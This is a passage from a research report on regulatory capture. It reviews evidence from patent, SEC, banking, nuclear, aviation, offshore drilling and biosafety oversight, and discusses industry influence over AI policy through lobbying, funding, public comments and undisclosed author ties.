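These results make it likely that examiners had a job-related motive, but they don't show that anyone struck a bargain. Chicago Booth Review's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* points out that the data cannot show whether examiners approved applications because they hoped for a job. Tabakovic and Wollmann acknowledge that an unspoken understanding, or a social norm against annoying a potential employer, would produce the same figures.

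Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seem to behave differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. To measure how hard each lawyer had pushed, the researchers used the damages the SEC obtained, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

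SEC lawyers who left for private firms obtained higher damages in cases where there were any, but their other enforcement results did not differ from their colleagues'. The differences were clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for this kind of work, rather than the median firm, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% greater likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% greater likelihood of a charge against the chief executive, though the last result is only borderline significant. The study therefore shows tougher enforcement only among lawyers bound for specialist firms, not among everyone bound for private practice.

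SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms had cases that ended in tougher penalties, perhaps because those firms hire the most able lawyers. deHaan and colleagues tried to account for ability using lawyers' education and experience, which are crude measures. Whether these lawyers were more able or worked harder may not matter much to the public, since the penalties were tougher either way. On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker among lawyers bound for specialist firms if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff.

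A bigger problem is that the SEC does not name the companies it investigated but never charged. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do so most discreetly by letting an investigation lapse, and the study would miss it. Michael Smallberg of a watchdog group said in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* that his organisation had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

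The two studies also make different comparisons. Tabakovic and Wollmann could test whether an examiner treated a future employer better than other firms. deHaan and colleagues mostly compared lawyers with other lawyers, because 60% of those who left for private firms appeared in only one case. A lawyer could be tougher than her colleagues in general and still go easy on one firm. Both patterns may exist among the patent examiners. Patents granted by examiners who later left received 6 to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, except where a likely employer was involved. Tabakovic and Wollmann mention similar findings for credit analysts, who gave slightly higher ratings to companies that later hired them, although one study found such analysts more accurate overall.

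Examiners and SEC lawyers also do different jobs. A junior examiner works alone, and supervisors approve most decisions with little scrutiny, so a favour is easy to give and the firm knows who gave it. SEC lawyers work in teams on public cases, where winning a large penalty shows their skill to law firms that defend companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise finds that researchers' conclusions about the revolving door depend on the agency they study.

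### Industry money in AI research

Studies of conflicts of interest in AI research have so far measured industry involvement and which papers get attention, rather than whether industry funding changes findings. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) tracks the share of language-processing papers with at least one industry author. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry-funded papers receive more citations than other papers and increasingly cite one another over research that industry did not fund.

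If an overseer learns about AI mainly from the most cited papers, this pattern could lead to informational capture. But companies have more computing power and can pay for experiments that universities can't afford, so their papers may receive more citations because they are more useful. Citation counts can't separate these explanations. A study like the Cochrane review would have to compare what industry-funded and other researchers conclude about the same question, such as whether a particular safeguard works.

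No study appears to have linked the later jobs of AI overseers to their earlier decisions. Such a study would need roughly 500 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 8.5 percentage points, the smaller of the main patent estimates. An AI testing institute may not make that many decisions about whole models in decades. Researchers could instead study smaller choices, such as how severely each evaluator rates individual flaws, if the institutes kept those records and shared them.

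### Which ties show bias

Bias is clearest when a decision benefits one identifiable company that can reward the person or organisation making it. Studies found it among committee members who advised only the sponsor, among examiners handling a future employer's applications, and in S&P's bond ratings for issuers likely to pay high fees. They found little sign of it among committee members with ties to several competing companies, or among SEC lawyers who merely expected to leave for private practice. Studies that combine both kinds of tie can therefore find a weak effect or none, though this would not explain why Cooper and Golec found a negative one.

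Researchers also disagree because a favourable decision can be correct. An overseer who is lenient towards a company may be biased, or may have learned something from it that others don't know. The voting studies compare members with one another but don't check how the drugs turned out. The patent and ratings studies did check later outcomes, with opposite results. Examiners' favours went to weaker patents, while issuer-paid ratings predicted defaults better.

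Excluding everyone with a tie can also remove much of a committee's expertise, as Cooper and Golec found. A narrower rule could exclude people tied to a single company and admit those who work with several competitors. That rule would not exclude the patent examiners, who had no tie to declare when they made their decisions and were lenient even towards firms that never hired them.

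## Interviews and document counts on industry influence over AI policy

Researchers who study patents or bond ratings can compare thousands of decisions. AI regulators have made few decisions, so researchers have mostly interviewed people who follow AI policy closely, or counted what appears in news reports, public comments and lobbying records. These methods provide a good deal of evidence about how companies try to influence policy, but very little about whether they succeed.

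### What policy experts described

Wei and colleagues appear to have done the first systematic study of capture in American AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke with one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, and ten people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. The researchers found interviewees through published lists of experts, web searches and referrals from people they knew. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

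Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies and rules that put duties on businesses that use a model instead of its developer. Some also feared lax enforcement. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. One of the three thought AI companies weren't seeking such barriers because they had not yet sold their products successfully, a reason that has weakened since 2024.

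The interviewer showed people a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy. These were the most common answers:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling policymakers that regulation would help China win an AI arms race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying by trade associations |
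| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories or giving them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of the data used to train a model |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Dismissing experts outside industry as outdated |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles or co-hosting media events |

Only four interviewees named donations and gifts as a means of industry influence, though another expected them to become important. Some saw little problem yet with the revolving door between government and industry, while others thought the problem would grow once rules were in force, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them.

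The former congressional staffer gave an example of informational capture. Companies like to argue over technical details because they know their systems far better than any official does. An official who agrees to debate those details will probably lose the argument, and groups without engineers drop out of it.

The counts show which channels these experts had in mind, but not how much each one affects policy. Because the interviewer supplied the list, people may have picked channels they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Policy experts also read the same reports and go to the same events, so 15 people naming agenda-setting is weaker evidence than 15 independent observations. Nobody from a developer was interviewed to give a different account. Even so, most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was captured at the time.

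### Patterns in news reports

In a paper presented in June 2026, Birhane and colleagues looked for 27 patterns of capture in 100 news articles. They based the list of patterns on earlier research and on discussions among seven experts, who met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. They drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection of articles about capture that the experts had put together. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the periods around four events between 2023 and 2025: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

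The articles contained 249 instances of the patterns. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The most frequent category was narrative capture, in which companies shape public debate by, for example, exaggerating what AI can do or playing down its risks. The most common argument, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. The second most frequent category was evasion of the law, which included ignoring copyright, privacy, labour or competition laws and interpreting them in a self-serving way.

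It is odd to count evasion of the law as capture. A company that ignores copyright law may escape its overseer, but it hasn't made the overseer serve its interests. If Reuters is reporting the case because an authority has taken the company to court, the article may even be evidence that oversight works. The search also favoured such stories, since "antitrust" was one of the search terms that could qualify an article for the sample.

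Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports. Most lobbying happens in private, whereas speeches and lawsuits make news, so a low count in news reports doesn't mean lobbying is rare. The interviews are probably a better guide here, and 13 of 17 pointed to advocacy.

The labels were also hard to apply consistently. Two team members read each article separately. They chose the same labels for 21 articles, had at least one in common for 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This procedure is reasonable, but another team using the same list could easily get a total far from 249.

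The average number of patterns per article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three around the French summit in early 2025. Companies may have been trying harder, or reporters may have been paying more attention. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, a much stronger conclusion than their counts support. The list of patterns is more useful than the totals because investigators can use it to decide what to look for.

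### Evidence in public comments

A US federal agency must generally publish a draft rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before it decides. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that well-resourced participants can gain an advantage in this process through the volume of technical information they submit. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined what evidence companies and others supply.

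The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information from ten agencies. Removing very short comments, near-duplicates from mass campaigns and unreadable files left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations, checked its accuracy against hand-labelled documents, and sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

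A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities, civil society organisations and government bodies cited more than twice as many, trade associations cited about two-thirds more, and individuals cited fewer. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

The researchers found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how much they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. More than half of all commenters cited themselves at least once, but 38 of the 779 made 55% of the self-citations, and civil society organisations were the largest group among those 38. In one exploratory comparison, 64% of the businesses' self-cited research had not yet been through peer review, compared with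 38.5% for universities.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That seems right given what they measured, but citations are a poor measure of information. Regulators often depend on a company for facts that nobody else has published, so the company has no outside source to cite. Holding length constant also removes much of the volume that worried Wagner. A company that submits 80 pages may cite less per page than a university and still take up far more of an official's time.

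Tran and colleagues call civil society organisations "honest brokers", meaning experts who widen the choices before a policymaker, and businesses "issue advocates", who narrow them. But they did not record which policies each comment supported, and an advocate can cite forty papers that all support the same policy.

They also could not test whether any of the comments influenced the rules, since many of the proposals have not yet led to one. The earlier research they summarise from other fields is mixed. Some studies found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. In a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them, perhaps to make the rule easier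 to defend in court.

### Company ties that authors did not disclose

Policymakers also get advice from academics, whom they may take to be independent. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (September 2024) that the evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". The paper listed only universities and research institutes as its seventeen authors' affiliations.

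Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, pointed out that five of the seventeen authors also had for-profit affiliations that their paper did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together AI. In October 2024 the seventeen added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the paper gave their personal views, but the note did not name those authors or the companies. A revised version in 2025 listed many of the authors' company roles.

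The omission matters because demands for more evidence can delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries made such demands for that reason. A legislator might have read the paper more sceptically knowing that some authors' companies stood to gain from delay. But the omission doesn't show that those companies influenced the text. The other twelve authors signed the same recommendations, which included more transparency from developers, reporting of harmful incidents and possibly a register of capable models. Casper and colleagues checked only this paper for undisclosed ties, and they did so while criticising its argument. Nobody appears to have counted how often papers on AI policy leave out such ties.

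### Lobbying and election spending

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report what they spend. According to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report on these filings, Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in previous years. More than half of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined total came in the second quarter, when they spent a record $3.17 million, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

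Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) put first-quarter spending by eleven technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million. These totals cover federal lobbying on all subjects, so Meta's figure includes spending unrelated to AI. The filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but don't show how much it spent on each.

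Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterm elections to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. That is about thirty times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Campaign Legal Center campaigns against this kind of spending, and official filings can't fully confirm its total because some of the donations are undisclosed. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them.

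The interviews from early 2024 are therefore out of date on political money, which few of the experts thought important at the time. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links a spike in spending in the third quarter of 2026 to bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of stricter rules. A company that expects to lose may spend more than one that is already getting the policies it wants, so high spending is not in itself a sign of success.

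### From influence to capture

The evidence on AI is strong on only one part of Carpenter and Moss's test, industry action. Companies plainly try to influence policy, and some super PACs state their aims openly. The evidence is weak on what the public interest is and whether policy has moved away from it.

Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested 14 goals for AI regulation in the public interest. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Experts might therefore disagree about whether a rule that sacrifices some safety for faster innovation reflects capture or a sensible compromise.

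There is even less evidence that policy shifted. Birhane and colleagues cite documents obtained by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory as showing that technology companies weakened safety obligations in EU rules and won exemptions for some of their main AI products. This is closer to evidence of capture than any count of news articles, because it concerns what the rules require. Establishing capture would still require comparing the rules with what officials would have decided without the pressure.

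The AI Act would be a good case for that comparison. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described industry attempts to widen its exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Researchers could compare each successive draft with the Act's stated aim of a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and with the dates of meetings and written submissions. They could then check whether provisions that companies opposed were weakened more often than similar provisions they ignored, and whether the changes followed the companies' requests.

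Even a close match could mean that the companies had the better argument. Officials' internal assessments would help distinguish persuasion from capture. If an agency's specialists accepted a company's objection, the change may have been an honest correction. If the specialists rejected it but their superiors made the change anyway, capture is more plausible, especially if this happened repeatedly.

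To study industry influence over enforcement, researchers would need records of how an overseer treated similar incidents at different companies, including investigations it opened and then dropped. The EU's AI Office could start keeping such records now, though collecting enough cases to see a pattern may take years.

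## Case records of inspectors in banking, nuclear power, aviation and oil drilling

Older industries have the kind of internal records that researchers lack for AI. After a financial crisis, a plane crash or an oil spill, official investigators can obtain emails and question staff, so their reports often describe how inspectors dealt with a company day to day. The four cases below involve inspectors who worked close to the people they checked, an arrangement that some AI companies now cite as a precedent for inviting evaluators inside.

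### Bank examiners inside Goldman Sachs

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks and stations examiners inside them. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why those examiners had missed the dangers that led to the 2008 crisis. Beim interviewed staff and concluded that examiners deferred to the banks and feared contradicting their own superiors. Because everyone wanted consensus, warnings grew weaker as they moved up the organisation. One employee reported seeing capture "set in" within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up, even if some of them proved disruptive.

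After Congress gave the Federal Reserve more authority in 2010, the New York Fed hired specialist examiners. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience helping banks follow the rules. The New York Fed placed her inside Goldman Sachs and fired her after seven months. ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes* draws on about 46 hours of conversations she secretly recorded between November 2011 and May 2012. In This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*, a supervisor tells her how an examiner should talk and act to succeed at the Fed.

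Some of the recordings concern a deal in which Goldman took a fee to hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander, which helped Santander meet a capital requirement. A senior New York Fed official thought the deal was legal but shady. After the examiners questioned Goldman about it, one of them suggested reassuring Goldman that their questions were not criticism, because otherwise it might disclose less in future. The examiners depended on Goldman for information, and that was enough to make at least this one cautious, even though nobody had offered the examiner anything.

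Segarra says the New York Fed fired her because she refused to soften her finding that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed said it fired her "entirely on performance grounds", PBS reported. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds, without deciding which account was true.

The recordings are better evidence of how the examiners behaved than of why Segarra lost her job. She chose what to record, and 46 hours is only about 4% of a full-time examiner's work over seven months. But the recordings fit what other employees had told Beim two years earlier. Before a Senate hearing in November 2014, the Federal Reserve Board announced a review of whether examiners' views were reaching senior officials. ProPublica reported that Dudley defended his staff at the hearing and said that supervision was stronger than ever.

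### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Since 1978 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own employees, called resident inspectors, at American nuclear plants, and each plant now has at least two. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety complaints from plant workers. They can't shut down a reactor themselves, but the NRC can. Because they usually live nearby, the NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships.

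The NRC also limits how long resident inspectors can stay at one plant, but it has repeatedly relaxed the limit to save money or fill posts. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, recounts that the limit was originally three years and rose to five in 1981, when high mortgage rates made moving expensive and many inspectors were leaving. The later move to seven years began as a way to save $1.75 million. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, explains that the commission raised the limit to ten years in September 2025 because it was struggling to fill posts. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's staff had concluded that other safeguards would reveal any loss of objectivity.

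There is little evidence on whether the limits work. Callan wrote that the five-year limit appeared to have helped inspectors stay objective, but gave no measurements. In November 1997 the average resident inspector had been at their current plant for 1.4 years, and the average senior resident for 2.1. Over the previous fiscal year, 22% of inspectors had left the programme. With that turnover, inexperience may have been a bigger problem than familiarity. Congress's audit office, the GAO, had argued in 1983 that there were better ways to protect objectivity than forcing inspectors to move. One possibility is to have them inspect other sites, as NRC (2026) guidance requires resident inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities to do for at least a week a year.

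The programme's worst known failure came to light in March 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. If the lining and the backup systems had both failed, the reactor core would probably have melted. The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years.

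GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that the resident inspectors had seen many of the warning signs without understanding them. Unexplained leakage had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, still below the legal limit of 1. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, cleaned the plant's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, mostly because boric acid kept building up on them. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one inspector photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid in 2000. The inspector did not remember them, but said they wouldn't have worried him because he would have expected FirstEnergy to deal with the problem before restarting the reactor.

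The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer and therefore inspected the plant less. The regional office knew something about the leaks but sent no extra inspectors. In 2000 the NRC also began to leave minor problems out of its inspection reports, and the leaks no longer appeared in them.

Much of this looks like ignorance and misplaced trust. A more distant inspector might not have done any better, since the regional inspector who oversaw work on the lid in 2000 had not seen the NRC's own warnings about boric acid.

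Concern for the company may have played a larger part in the NRC's later decision to let FirstEnergy delay an inspection. In August 2001, after workers found similar cracks at a plant in South Carolina, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled its reactor in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by December, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. GAO found that the staff had underestimated the risk, and that even their estimate exceeded what the agency normally accepted. The records were too thin for GAO to judge whether the decision had been reasonable.

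The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what inspecting sooner would cost FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised that report, according to ENR. But the NRC's request for inspections did lead to the discovery of the hole before there was an accident.

The NRC responded with better training and more thorough checks of reactor lids. It rejected GAO's advice to find new ways of spotting early decline and to write guidance on when to shut a plant. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) announced that it would cut routine inspection by about 38%, from about 2,000 hours a year to about 1,250 at a typical two-reactor site.

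King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, justified the cut by noting that events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60% over 25 years. He conceded that nobody could calculate exactly how many hours of inspection a given level of safety requires. Inspection may have produced some of the improvement, in which case the trend is a poor reason to inspect less. King also proposed spending fewer hours reviewing boric acid corrosion and ending the team visits that check how well each plant finds and fixes its own problems.

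In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell objected to ending the team visits. He argued that inspectors not assigned to a plant should still assess it, and backed a plan to send a smaller team every three years. He also noted that under the new rules some problems would appear only in the companies' own records. The outside teams would therefore be one of the few ways to discover what the resident inspectors had decided not to report.

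### Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines can fly it, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of the checking on its behalf. Under an older system, the FAA appointed these employees and they reported to it. From 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. An FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

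Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had known of the danger for years. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to the software and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but nobody told the FAA.

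Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down its MCAS software, since a new function might have meant more FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. In 2013 Boeing staff proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and one of the FAA's representatives at the company agreed. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded felt undue pressure in their work, and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it.

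The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers in disputes over protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cables from engine debris and the 787's fuel tanks from lightning. Neither problem caused the two crashes, but engineers who expect their managers to overrule them have less reason to raise concerns.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf and to assign these employees advisers from its own staff. Manufacturers face fines for interfering with the employees' work for the FAA. The FAA must also examine critical new design features itself before it delegates any work on them. Boeing still pays and promotes its employees who act for the FAA. In September 2025, the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue final safety certificates for some finished aircraft, a task it had taken away after the crashes.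 Boeing and the FAA's own inspectors do this in alternate weeks.

### The agency that sold oil leases and policed drilling

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. Stricter safety rules could slow drilling and so reduce the revenue by which politicians judged the agency.

In September 2008, the Interior Department's inspector general reported on a Colorado office that took the government's share of production as oil and gas instead of cash and then sold it. About a third of the staff had accepted gifts from the industry, two of them on at least 135 occasions between them. Some had also used drugs or had sexual relationships with people from the companies. These employees handled sales and had no role in safety.

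A second report covered safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana. The inspector general finished investigating before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers, but published the report a month after the explosion. Inspectors had accepted meals, hunting trips and tickets to sports events. One inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it. An informant alleged that companies had filled in inspection forms in pencil for inspectors to copy over in ink. Investigators checked 556 files but could not confirm this.

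Many of the inspectors and company employees had known each other since childhood, and people moved easily between the agency and the companies. The gifts had become less common after 2007, when the agency dismissed a senior official for accepting them. A different office had approved the drilling that ended in the Deepwater Horizon disaster, so the report does not show that the gifts caused it.

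Lack of staff and knowledge is a more direct explanation for weak oversight of the rigs. According to the commission that President Obama appointed after the spill, the Gulf had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities, while the Pacific had five inspectors for 23 facilities. Some inspectors relied on company employees to explain the equipment they were inspecting. The government soon told inspectors not to handle cases involving relatives, close friends or recent employers. By October 2011 it had split the agency into separate bodies for leasing, revenue and safety.

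### Employers, tenure, managers and mission

The Boeing case is the only one in which the company employed the inspectors, and the only one in which inspectors clearly knew of a deadly problem that the regulator didn't know about. Public employment makes it easier for inspectors to report bad news, but it doesn't help them recognise it. The inspectors at Davis-Besse worked for the public and didn't understand what they saw.

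Tenure limits seem less useful than their popularity suggests. If deference can set in within three weeks, as one employee told Beim, a limit of five or ten years comes far too late to prevent it. Moving an inspector to another platform near Lake Charles would not have ended friendships that dated from childhood. Rotation should help most when an inspector has grown used to a problem, because a newcomer might ask why workers clean the same air coolers so often, though the newcomer must also know enough to doubt the answer.

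Weak support from managers is a more consistent pattern. Beim's interviewees feared contradicting their bosses, FAA managers overruled their engineers, and the NRC's regional office sent nobody to help at Davis-Besse. Managers sometimes have good reasons to overrule an inspector, and outsiders could judge those reasons if they were written down. GAO could not do this for Davis-Besse because the NRC had recorded so few of its reasons.

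The Minerals Management Service had the clearest conflict between promoting an industry and policing it, but taking promotion out of an agency's mission doesn't end the pressure to favor the industry. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s so that the new NRC would only regulate, yet the NRC's inspector general still found staff worrying about a plant owner's finances. Congress also removed promotion from the FAA's duties in 1996, long before the agency certified the 737 MAX. The NRC now says its role includes "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society".

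### Cases that began with a failure

Most of these reports were written because something had gone wrong, which makes it risky to infer causes from them. Every American nuclear plant had resident inspectors, and the others did not develop a hole like the one at Davis-Besse, so having resident inspectors can't by itself explain the failure. If inspectors at another plant understood an early leak and had it repaired, Congress would have had no reason to order an inquiry. Investigators also know the outcome when they review the evidence. A clogged filter looks like an obvious warning once a hole has been found, but inspectors see many clogged filters that don't signal a serious problem.

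The NRC could learn more from its own records by comparing how many problems inspectors report in their second and eighth years at a plant, adjusting for the plant's age and condition. The 2026 cut in inspection hours will be harder to evaluate because it applies to every plant, leaving no comparison group.

The alternating weeks of certification at Boeing come closer to an experiment. Whether Boeing or the FAA issues a certificate depends on the calendar, so researchers could compare the defects that each finds before delivery and those that airlines find afterwards. The comparison would be fair only if Boeing could not hold back its more doubtful aircraft for its own weeks.

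## Scientists overseeing dangerous biology

In biology, scientists have often written the safety rules themselves, and the American agency that enforces many of those rules also funds the research. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors at least work for public bodies that don't run banks or reactors. Biology's arrangement dates from the 1970s, when biologists first learned to join DNA from different organisms.

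### Asilomar and the recombinant DNA committee

In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They worried that someone might create bacteria with new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee. As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the pause, although nobody had the power to punish them for breaking it.

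About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to end the pause. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Some experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice, while riskier ones required special laboratories or weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab. A few kinds of work, such as cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, would have to wait. NIH turned these principles into guidelines in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants.

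Most of the participants were biologists. A few lawyers and some journalists attended, but nobody represented laboratory technicians or people who lived near the laboratories. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause.

When Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier experiments in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own pause and appointed a panel of residents from outside the field. After months of hearings, the panel recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards. This suggests that lay reviewers are not necessarily hostile to science, though a single panel in a university city is weak evidence.

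NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee began with very few members from outside science. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged the committee and added more nonscientists, but he also approved the first major relaxation of NIH's research guidelines. By the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA experiments no longer needed the committee's approval. Congress had considered several bills to regulate the work, but biologists lobbied against them and none passed.

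Experiments had shown that the weakened bacteria survived poorly outside the laboratory, and nobody had fallen ill from a recombinant organism, so an honest regulator would probably have relaxed the rules too. A critic could still call this capture, because scientists benefited from the looser rules. Scientists also produced most of the evidence and judged it themselves, so outsiders had to take a good deal on trust.

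Defenders of self-regulation cite Asilomar because scientists stopped work before any accident and then wrote rules that lasted, while critics cite it because a narrow group chose which questions to discuss and left out deliberate misuse. That omission mattered more after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the US government later set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to advise on research that others might turn into a weapon. Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014) point out in *Antipodal Biosecurity?* that American planners built oversight of misuse on the older system for recombinant DNA, which had local committees and was based at NIH.

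### The bird flu papers

In autumn 2011, the biosecurity board had to advise on two papers about the H5N1 bird flu virus. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. NIH's infectious disease institute had funded both studies.

In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the board, writes that it was asked for advice only after White House security staff had seen the finished manuscripts. Ehrlich adds that the experiments had clearly belonged from early on to the categories that official reports in 2004 and 2007 had marked for special scrutiny. Someone should have raised the question when the scientists were designing the work.

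*One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that in December 2011 all 23 board members voted to recommend that the journals leave out key details and share them only with researchers who needed them. The journals and the scientists agreed, although no law required them to. The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's.

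The board reversed its position for both scientific and practical reasons. The revised papers included more information on how well the viruses spread, and Fouchier had explained that ferrets infected through the air did not die. Most of the board concluded that the research was less dangerous than it had seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that members had also found they "couldn't make redaction work", because no international system existed for passing the details to the right people and no agency would take on the job.

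Another member, Michael Osterholm, wrote to NIH after the March meeting and accused it of choosing the agenda and speakers to produce the result it wanted. He objected that the board had heard mainly from flu researchers who had an interest in such work continuing. The board had also been under public pressure from scientists. In February, 22 scientists and health officials had called for full publication at the end of a meeting at the World Health Organization.

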